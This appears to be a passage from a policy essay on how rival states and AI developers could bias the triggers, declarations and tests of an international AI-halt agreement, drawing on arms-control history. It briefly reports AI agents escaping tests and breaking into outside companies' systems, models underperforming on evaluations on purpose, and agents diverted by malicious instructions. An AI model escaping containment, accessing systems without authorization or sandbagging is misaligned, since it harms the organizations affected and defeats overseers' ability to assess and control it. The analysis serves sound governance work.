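In 1898 Russia was behind and losing ground, so it stood to gain from an early freeze, as a leader with a shrinking lead does. A call for a freeze therefore suggests that the caller expects to lose ground, whether it is ahead or behind, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the caller's warning is true. Russia had a selfish reason to warn about the arms race, yet the First World War broke out 16 years later.

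### Costly acts that could show sincerity

A sincere leader and a strategic one can call for a halt in the same words, so outsiders have to look at what each is willing to give up. Suppose a slowdown by rivals is worth G to a leader that cares only about its position, and some sacrifice by the leader would raise the chance of that slowdown by q. The sacrifice may also improve the leader's reputation, a benefit worth R. A purely strategic leader would give up at most qG + R, while one that also values the reduction in danger, at S, would give up as much as qG + R + S. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart only by a sacrifice greater than qG + R.

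For example, if G is $20 billion, q is 5% and R is $500 million, a strategic leader would pay up to $1.5 billion. It would pay less if rivals were less likely to follow. Trump and Xi had both rejected a slowdown by mid-September, so any sacrifice Anthropic made after that was unlikely to persuade China to slow down, and even a moderate one is some evidence of sincerity. But the gain in reputation could be large. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices.

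Of Anthropic's commitments, the one that sacrifices the most is probably its delay in pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The timing also counts in Anthropic's favor. In 1958, the American and Soviet governments offered to stop nuclear testing after finishing their tests, whereas Anthropic delayed a training run it had not yet started, without waiting for its rivals.

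Several things make the delay weaker evidence than it looks:

- It applies to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes. The company can keep improving its methods in the meantime.
- Part of the purpose was to protect the model's parameters from theft. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that the work included fixing more than 18,000 internal security issues. A company that cared only about its lead would also want to do this.
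- Outsiders cannot easily check when the run would otherwise have begun.
- Amodei announced the delay on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion. Announcing it before the sale could have lowered the share price, so it would have been a more convincing sacrifice.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment. Skilled engineers are scarce, so if the reassignment lasts, it may well set Anthropic back more than the delay does. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports a third commitment, which is a smaller sacrifice: Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

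Amodei's proposed legislation would require more. Faisal reports that under it, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities. Raschka puts the best open-weight Chinese model 93 days behind the best closed models, so if only American companies had to wait, the rule could erase most of their public lead. It would affect Anthropic's position among American companies much less, because they would all have to wait. Supporting a bill also carries little risk until it has a real chance of passing.

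These commitments are evidence that Anthropic will give up some of its lead for safety. They would be hard to explain if the company thought the danger was a fiction, as some of its Chinese critics suggest. But none of them requires it to give up a lasting advantage to a rival. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but his promise leaves that judgment to Anthropic and doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. Letting an outside body order a halt at a stated level of ability would be much more convincing, and so would an offer to relax chip controls in return for a slowdown that inspectors could verify in China.

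### Paying the follower to stop

If China will not accept permanent second place, it will not agree to a halt that preserves the whole American lead. One remedy is a catch-up allowance, which lets the follower keep training under supervision for a while after the leader stops.

In the leader-follower example, a general halt at 112 leaves the follower 9 points behind, and a halt at 140 leaves it 2 behind. Giving the follower an allowance of *a* points at the earlier halt would reduce the gap to 9 − *a*. Let p be the extra risk of disaster from waiting until 140, D the harm a disaster would do, and v the value of a point of relative position. The follower should then prefer the earlier halt when pD is greater than (7 − *a*)v. If the leader assigns the same values to D and v, it should prefer the earlier halt when pD is greater than (*a* − 7)v.

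Suppose waiting adds a 2% risk of a disaster as bad as losing 100 points, which is an expected loss of 2 points (pD = 2v). Without an allowance, the follower would hold out for a halt at 140. With any allowance between 5 and 9 points, both parties would prefer to stop at 112. The follower would take about six weeks to use an allowance of 7 points.

But the allowance produces a second party with models close to the trigger, and perhaps with weaker security. It also leaves the leader and follower nearly level when the halt ends, which Stafford and colleagues found can make a race either safer or more dangerous. A leader that refused any allowance for these reasons might be sincere, but it would need to show that letting the follower gain a few more points was more dangerous than letting both race for months longer.

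The leader could also share the benefits of its models, such as new medicines, cheap access for the follower's companies or methods for making AI safe, while the follower stays behind in training. Stafford and Trager's model of a technology-sharing pact suggests that such an exchange can work if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. However, the follower would have to trust the leader to keep sharing. A company can cut off access to a model within minutes, though medical discoveries and safety methods are harder to take back once shared.

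Direct compensation has a good record in environmental policy. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, and its members later set up a fund to help pay for the transition. But giving up refrigerants does not put a country at a military disadvantage, and a government that wants advanced AI for military reasons may refuse any amount of money to stay behind.

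China would probably value access to chips more than cash, but chips would also help it train faster if the halt collapsed. Negotiators could reduce that risk by releasing the chips in stages or by renting out computing power in data centers that inspectors can shut down. Either arrangement would require relaxing the export controls that Amodei wants to keep.

Compensation also gives both parties a new reason to cheat. If the allowance depends on the measured gap, the follower can get a larger allowance by leaving its best model out of its declaration, and the leader can shrink that allowance by hiding its own best model. Fixing the allowance before anyone measures the gap would remove this incentive, but the amount might then be too low for the follower to accept or too high for the leader.

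## Wording the trigger to favor one country's program

A party that knows whether it wants an early or late halt can try to get it through the wording of the agreement. Its negotiators can argue openly for a favorable definition, often for a good reason, without hiding models or relying on friendly experts. Once adopted, the definition favors their country at every later step.

Suppose country A's companies keep their best models private, while country B's publish theirs for anyone to download. A's negotiators propose a trigger that covers only downloadable models, because nobody can recall those once they are published. B's negotiators want it to cover models that companies use internally, because outsiders cannot see what those models do. Both arguments are sound, but each side's trigger would stop the other country's program first.

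| Wording | Program it binds first |
|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | One that needs the most computation for a given result |
| Limit on capability | One with the most capable models, however cheaply it made them |
| Halt on training | One that has yet to build a strong model |
| Halt on use | One that runs the most copies of its models |
| Released models only | One that publishes early |
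| Internal models too | One that keeps its best models in-house |
| Open-weight models only | At present, China's |
| Closed models only | At present, the United States' |
| Exemption for models that predate the agreement | A latecomer's |
| Exemption for research | One that depends on releasing its models |
| Exemption for defense | One that civilian companies run |
| Halt until a fixed date | One that cannot stockpile chips in the meantime |
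| Halt until someone proves safety | One with weaker safety research |

If a halt covers only training, a leader can use its idle training chips to run more copies of its finished models, including copies that do research. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that a widely used model can consume far more computation answering users than it did in training.

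### Three numbers

Legislators and treaty drafters have set compute thresholds at very different levels. The costs below are extrapolated from MIRI's estimate that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1 million, assuming that cost rises in proportion to computation.

| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Rough cost of such a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | $1 million |
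| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to assess and reduce it | $10 million |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency duties, heaviest for companies with revenue above $500 million | $100 million |

The European and Californian thresholds determine who has to do more paperwork and testing, so legislators could set them high without leaving anything dangerous entirely unregulated. Either would be very permissive as a ban. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that its own threshold is low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take. That threshold is also below the computation used for two near-frontier models from 2025, China's DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

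A ban at 10²⁴ would therefore have stopped both models, while a ban at 10²⁵ would have stopped neither. A country whose companies train at that scale could propose 10²⁵, point out that European law already uses that threshold, and give up nothing. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, each tenfold difference between thresholds equals about 2.1 years of progress. At that rate, a model trained at MIRI's limit a little over four years from now would match a model trained at California's threshold today.

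The rules for counting compute can also be manipulated. According to *The role of compute thresholds*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates include only the final pre-training run. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A developer that spends 8 × 10²³ FLOP on pre-training and 4 × 10²³ on fine-tuning would be under a limit of 10²⁴ if only pre-training counted, but over it under the EU's rules. Developers that rely heavily on fine-tuning would therefore want a limit that counts only pre-training.

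Even the definition of a single operation can favor one side. Newer chips can train models with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which is faster but less precise. If a treaty counted two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation, a developer with these chips could perform twice as many operations under the same cap. The MIRI draft prevents this by using the higher of the raw count and the 16-bit equivalent.

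### Why a compute limit favors efficient developers

A model's capability depends on the amount of computation used to train it and on how efficiently the developer uses that computation. If a developer with efficiency e wants to use C operations, its effective computation under a cap of L operations is e × C when C is below the cap, and e × L otherwise.

Suppose country A trains with 10²⁵ FLOP. Country B has fewer chips and uses only 10²⁴, but its methods are three times as efficient, so its run is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with A's methods. A is ahead by a factor of 3.3. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, A has to cut its run by 90% while B changes nothing, which puts B ahead by a factor of three. A capability trigger would have applied to A first before the cap, but would apply to B first once the cap is in force.

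It's unclear which country has more to gain from this. China lags only slightly despite having a much smaller share of computing power, which suggests that its companies use that power more efficiently. But some of them train their models on the outputs of American models, and a halt might end that. The leading American companies also keep their best methods secret.

Scher and colleagues try to limit the advantage with a whitelist. Under their draft, runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods that the treaty's technical body has approved. But the owner of a secret method would presumably have to disclose it to that body to get it approved, and the body shares information about training runs with both Washington and Beijing. A company with valuable secrets might do without them rather than disclose them, so the whitelist would hinder it more than it would hinder a rival that uses published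 methods.

### Exemptions for research and defense

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service, although testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. This wording became central to a dispute in 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also describes a Google model that guessed credentials and got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

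Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Constantin also reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts the tests outside the office's authority. Euronews (2026) also raises the question of whether the act covers models that escape during testing, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*. But Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the act may cover a model even if its developer never releases it.

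The wording supports both sides. The developers meant to run sealed tests on unreleased models, which sounds like exempt research, but the agents broke into real companies' computers, so the tests took place in real-world conditions. Formal investigations could begin as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

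A halt agreement with the same exemption would have a serious gap. If a model breaks into a system during a test, that is strong evidence that it can carry out cyberattacks, but the developer could argue that the agreement did not cover the model yet. The companies with the largest internal programs, mostly American, would gain the most. Without any exemption, though, developers might avoid the tests most likely to reveal a danger.

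Exceptions based on purpose are easy to interpret too broadly. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body authorize exceptions for uses such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that designs drugs is medical technology, but it may also contain detailed knowledge of toxins. A country with a large drug industry would have more projects that qualify. The American and Chinese vetoes would guard against abuse but also let either country block the other's legitimate medical projects.

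The EU act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. In a halt agreement, such an exclusion would favor any government that can easily move a civilian project into its defense ministry, and it would exempt the uses that rivals fear most. The MIRI draft avoids this by applying its training limits to governments as well as companies.

### One dangerous trait or several

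The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, shows that a broad trigger can cover what most people would call human-level AI. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

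The bill also bans systems with a "precursor" trait, one that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill lists six such traits, any one of which makes a system illegal, even if its developer uses it only internally. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in a press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the ban would cover models already in use.

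That may well be what Sanders and Casar want, since they also propose a pause. But if a treaty used the same words, almost every serious developer could be in violation, and whoever chose which violations to pursue would make the real decision. A government could demand a halt to a rival's program for having a trait that its own models share. Parties could also dispute what "greatly" means. The testing organization METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI helped with research. Anthropic might dispute a rival's claim that a doubling counts as "greatly".

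In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework lists the safeguards it will apply at different levels of danger. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the model's cybersecurity rating alone required safeguards against it acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined strong cyber skills with the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

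The allegation mattered legally because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI had written the text, interpreted it and judged whether its model met the second condition, and it could still rewrite the framework later. Its reading may be what the drafters intended. But a treaty with the same ambiguity would let each party claim that either condition was enough to trigger a halt for a rival's model, while requiring both for its own.

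### Cut-off dates and limits that fit existing programs

The naval powers had similar arguments at the Washington conference of 1921 and 1922, which limited the size of their fleets. When the conference opened on November 12, 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the powers scrap the battleships they were still building. The American list of ships to scrap included Japan's *Mutsu*, which the Japanese navy had commissioned less than three weeks earlier. Japan insisted that the ship was finished and refused to give it up.

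Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older battleship instead. In return, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain won the right to build two new ones. Because of the dispute over whether the *Mutsu* counted as finished, the three countries also raised the agreed ceiling on replacement battleships by 5%, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 tons for Japan.

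The limit on cruisers, which are smaller warships, came from what navies already had or wanted. The treaty allowed up to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, which let Britain keep its new *Hawkins* class, at just under 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns. The American navy also wanted large cruisers that could cross the Pacific, so the limit did not favor Britain alone. It still turned out badly for Britain, because the treaty did not restrict the number of cruisers and the major navies began building them up to the maximum size. Britain needed many cruisers to protect its trade routes and would have been better off with a smaller maximum. A compute cap could have a similar effect if developers respond with many runs just under the limit.

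The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognizes a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so everyone knew that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. China had first tested a device in 1964. India, which tested one in 1974, could have joined only as a country without nuclear weapons. It never signed, and objected that the treaty discriminated between countries.

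The two cut-offs create different incentives. Nobody could rush to qualify for nuclear status, because the date had already passed when the treaty opened. But a date in the past tells each country exactly where it stands, and those on the wrong side may refuse to join. A date in the future hides some of that, at the price of a rush to beat it. (The 37 American nuclear tests before the 1958 moratorium were a rush of this kind.)

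The MIRI draft exempts models that already exist when it takes effect, which MIRI imagines would be one or two years after its proposal. Developers would therefore have a strong incentive to finish the largest training runs they could before then. Afterwards, they could keep using those models and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. A leader could keep a closed model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP, while a follower could use at most 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new one. Even if methods kept improving threefold each year, the follower would need more than four years to match the leader's model, and the draft's limits on research are meant to slow that improvement.

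Scher and colleagues have a practical reason for the exemption. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded their limit. Many could be downloaded, and a ban on using the downloadable ones would be impossible to enforce. That reason does not apply to closed models, which a company can switch off. A rule that exempted only models already available for download would preserve less of the leader's advantage, but the leader would be unlikely to accept it.

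### The condition for lifting a halt

A country that dislikes the trigger can still accept it if the halt will end on favorable terms. Finke compares several kinds of conditions for ending a halt by how accurately they track the danger and how easily signatories can verify them. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but inaccurate, because the models may be no safer when it runs out. Developers could also spend the halt preparing to advance quickly once it ends, which would most benefit the country that can build more data centers in the meantime.

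If a halt can be lifted only in the absence of AI incidents, a party that wants it to continue could cause an incident on purpose. If the halt can be lifted only when a joint international AI project exists, and that project must include a particular country, that country can prolong the halt by staying out.

Progress in safety research tracks the danger more closely, but negotiators would have to decide which kind of progress counts. One of Finke's examples is a capable model whose outputs researchers can explain through an exhaustive set of intelligible features. Anthropic has done much of the research behind that idea, so the condition would favor it over a developer that relies on other methods. Another possible condition is a mathematical proof that a model is safe. Finke notes that many developers consider this out of reach, so a leader could propose it as a rigorous standard and get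 a halt with no foreseeable end.

The Sanders and Casar bill would pause advanced development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. Within one country, voters can punish a government that never meets those conditions. If a treaty between rivals used the same conditions, a party that wanted the halt to continue could prolong it by delaying the regulator's budget or arguing over appointments.

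Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for easing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. This postpones the argument over conditions until the parties know more about the risks, but by then they will also know who would benefit from each condition. Finke would also allow a party to withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred, partly because the fastest construction of a large data center so far took about that long. A country that could restart training in four months would find this exit more useful than one that needed a year.

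### Fairer ways to choose the wording

Negotiators can reduce bias by agreeing on the wording before anyone knows whose model will trigger a halt. If no model is close to posing a danger, such as copying itself across the internet and surviving there, the parties may have little idea who will get there first. But nobody yet knows how to test well for such an ability, so early wording tends to be vague as well as fair. Waiting until the first alarming result allows more precise wording, but by then it will be obvious whose program the wording would hurt. A leader with a secret model may also know that it is close to the threshold when its rivals think everyone is far away. Negotiators could agree on the general capability and the burden of proof early and leave the test questions until later, which would at least limit what remained to be disputed.

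Another remedy is to combine several measures, so that no single definition decides the outcome. The error rates then depend heavily on how the measures are combined. Suppose a treaty uses compute, a capability test and evidence from real incidents. Each gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no danger, and misses a real danger 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the combined error rates are as follows.

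| Signals needed for a halt | Wrongful halt | Missed halt | Wrongful halt if a rival fakes one signal | Missed halt if the developer suppresses one signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.8% | 100% | 4% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 10% | 10% | 36% |
| All three | 0.01% | 49% | 0.3% | 100% |

The two-signal rule is the only one of these that neither a rival nor a developer can defeat by manipulating a single measure. It would still miss over a third of real dangers if the developer suppressed one signal, so a party that feared disaster more than delay might prefer to act on any single signal. The measures would also be less independent in practice than in the table, because a developer that concealed a model completely could defeat all three at once.

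*The role of compute thresholds* recommends using compute only as a first filter, as the conditional AI safety treaty would. This avoids halting a harmless model merely because its training used a lot of compute. But a small, efficient model can fall below the threshold even if it is dangerous, so the assessors would also need the power to examine models below it. The EU act gives the European Commission a similar power, letting it designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute.

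Scheduled revision could keep a compute cap from loosening as training becomes more efficient. To offset a threefold annual gain in efficiency, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that expert panels meet regularly to revise the limit, lowering it when a model matches an earlier level of performance with less computation. They cite the EU, where the Commission can update the threshold without putting a new law through the full Parliament.

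A treaty between rival countries usually needs their consent, whereas the European Commission does not need the consent of the companies it regulates. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. The old threshold then returns, and it becomes looser every month. A country that benefits from the looser threshold can therefore keep it by withholding approval.

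A formula written into the treaty would avoid repeated votes, but the parties would argue about the formula. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research estimating that better methods have the same effect as doubling computation every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. After three years, that estimate would put the cap at about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and the threefold estimate would put it at less than 4 × 10²². The country with the most efficient developers would prefer the higher cap and could cite respectable research to support it.

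Revising an agreement also gives a dissatisfied party a chance to demand more than an updated numerical limit. The Washington Naval Treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, and talks about replacing it began in 1934. Japan used the talks to demand the same overall naval limit as Britain and the United States. When both refused, Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the limits on its fleet ended with the treaty.

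## Choosing which models and training runs the assessors see

Once negotiators have agreed on the wording of the trigger, assessors need to know which models exist. They learn this mostly from declarations, in which parties list their own models and training runs. A party can influence the assessors' finding by choosing what to declare, even if everything it declares is true.

### Choices within a declaration

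Suppose a treaty requires each company to declare its most capable model and submit it for testing. A company in country A has a model that would probably meet the trigger, and the company wants to avoid an individual halt.

The company can call that model an unfinished experiment and declare last spring's product instead. If the treaty covers unfinished models, the company can submit a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, from before the stages that added the most skill. It can send the version that customers use, which refuses dangerous requests, although its own staff use one that doesn't. It can leave out tools such as a web browser and a program for running code, without which a model may be able to describe an attack but not carry it out. After running the tests several times, it can report the results it likes and dismiss the others as faulty trials. (Models can also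 score below their real ability on such tests, so even a complete set of results may be too low.)

Three checkpoints, two versions and two sets of tools make 12 possible submissions, and the company needs only one that stays under the trigger. A leader that wanted an early general halt could instead submit its strongest combination.

The EU AI Act limits developers' freedom to choose which models assessors see. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the act's criterion for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The usual criterion is training computation above 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers plan their computation in advance, so they normally know before training ends whether a model will cross this threshold. A developer can argue in its notice that the model is harmless despite meeting the criterion, but the Commission may disagree.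 The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

The duty to notify the Commission depends mainly on compute, so a developer cannot escape it by picking a favorable test score. But the Commission learns from a notice only that the model exists. The developer's choice of checkpoint, tools and results matters later, when someone has to judge what the model can do. At that point, the Commission can run its own evaluations instead of relying on the developer's selection.

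### The lowest of ten runs

A model's score varies from one run of a test to the next, partly because models generate their answers with some randomness. Suppose these errors are independent and normally distributed, and the model's true score is exactly at the trigger. A single run then has an even chance of reaching the trigger. If the developer runs the test several times and reports only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score reaches the trigger halves with each additional run.

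| Runs | Expected lowest score, in standard deviations below the true score | Chance that the lowest score reaches the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.1% |

In the leader-follower example, suppose the trigger is 112 and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The leader's true score reaches 112 at month 3. If the leader reports only the lowest of ten runs, each reported score is genuine, but the expected reported score doesn't reach 112 until the true score is roughly 118, about six weeks later.

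The average of all ten runs would have a typical error of only 0.32 standard deviations. Even the lowest score would be useful if assessors knew it came from ten runs, because they could add back the 1.54 standard deviations or assume the worst about any results the developer withheld. The developer gains from the selection only if it can hide the number of runs.

An accuser can do the same by reporting only the highest score from several runs. If a rival model's true score is 1.5 standard deviations below the trigger, a single run has a 7% chance of crossing it by luck, but the highest of ten runs has a 50% chance.

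### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Some AI companies have already selected scores in this way, although they wanted high scores. Chatbot Arena is a website that shows users two anonymous answers to a prompt, asks which is better, and ranks models by the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions privately in one month before the release of Llama 4.

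If all 27 versions had been equally good, the best score would still have been about two standard deviations too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so some of the advantage was probably real. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. An inspector who tests a model under a treaty likewise has no guarantee that it is the version in use.

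Frequent testing also gave companies data they could use to train for the test. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In an experiment, raising Arena's share of a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Besides protecting the scores, limiting private submissions would therefore give companies less data to train on. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing each company about three private versions at a time and permanently publishing every score.

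Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and had complained that its models appeared too rarely. The researchers disclosed this, and their opinion of the site does not affect the number of private versions.

### What Anthropic let outsiders see

The nonprofit METR evaluated Anthropic's models and research several times in 2026, with different access each time. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had 10 business days to run a few tests itself. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

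In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its feedback. But reviewers who see only a company's own report cannot check what it leaves out.

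Anthropic withheld evidence from readers of METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose whether its conclusions depended on redacted material. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists some of the missing material, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

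METR's estimate of a doubling therefore rested partly on evidence that readers could not see. According to Bot Mutiny, the benchmark data alone gave a rate between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the method. If a treaty had set its trigger at a doubling, the published evidence could not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed it, and a rival government would have had to trust METR.

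Anthropic had published its own answer in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of its risk report. The public version said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

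Anthropic's secrecy may have been justified, because evidence about how to speed up AI research could help competitors speed up theirs, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic. The redactions also did not prevent METR from publishing an alarming conclusion. But a company that wanted to hide that a trigger had been crossed could also claim to be keeping evidence from competitors.

A British parliamentary committee tried to get the unredacted report. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide it and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

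The number of redactions in a report doesn't reliably show how much a company has withheld, because the company can also leave information out of the report entirely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. An earlier METR review of an Anthropic report found no specific redactions to comment on, but the Anthropic report relied substantially on evidence that was not public.

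To spot an omission, assessors need a list of what a complete report should contain. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. A treaty could at least require a standard form that lists every checkpoint, version, set of tools and test run.

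### Testing a rival's models

A government can also be selective about whose models it tests. In September 2025, the US government's testing center, CAISI, evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

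The evaluation followed from President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI must also assess American systems, but NIST mentions a duty to publish only for the Chinese ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates", and NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. It is doubtful that an agency with that mission can judge impartially when a Chinese company should stop training.

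Some of the measures also favored American models. CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, which American models are unlikely to do. Its headline claim that an American model was 35% cheaper at similar performance was based on only one of the four American models.

In CAISI's defense, it ran American and Chinese models on the same benchmarks, and some of its results have been favorable to China. In November 2025, it called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had weak safeguards against cyberattacks but may resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI later estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, a larger gap than most others have estimated. But open models generally lag further on private tests, so the figure alone does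 not show bias.

Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3 in 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was well behind the frontier American models at offensive cyber tasks, but ahead of GLM-5.2. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on any of 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models succeeded on an average of 20.

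The two agencies tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. That is reasonable for measuring capability, since an insider or thief might also remove the safeguards, but the public uses those models with the safeguards on. The agencies ran only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how they had to host it, and their overall estimate of its ability depended on a single benchmark. Including a second country did not remove these limits, but it did make it harder for the US government to shape the result alone.

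Under a capability trigger, these results would count against the United States, because a model that can break into a browser on 20 of 41 tasks is closer to a cyber trigger than one that always fails. In a race, the American government has a reason to publicize that gap, but under an individual halt it would have a reason to keep it quiet. The larger risk in a halt agreement is that a government publishes every test of its rival's models but few tests of its own country's, since there can be no finding against a model that nobody tests.

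### How two false declarations came to light

North Korea first declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in May 1992. It reported about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Americium gradually builds up in plutonium after separation, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. Samples that inspectors took at the plant pointed to several operations over about three years, and the waste did not match the declared plutonium either.

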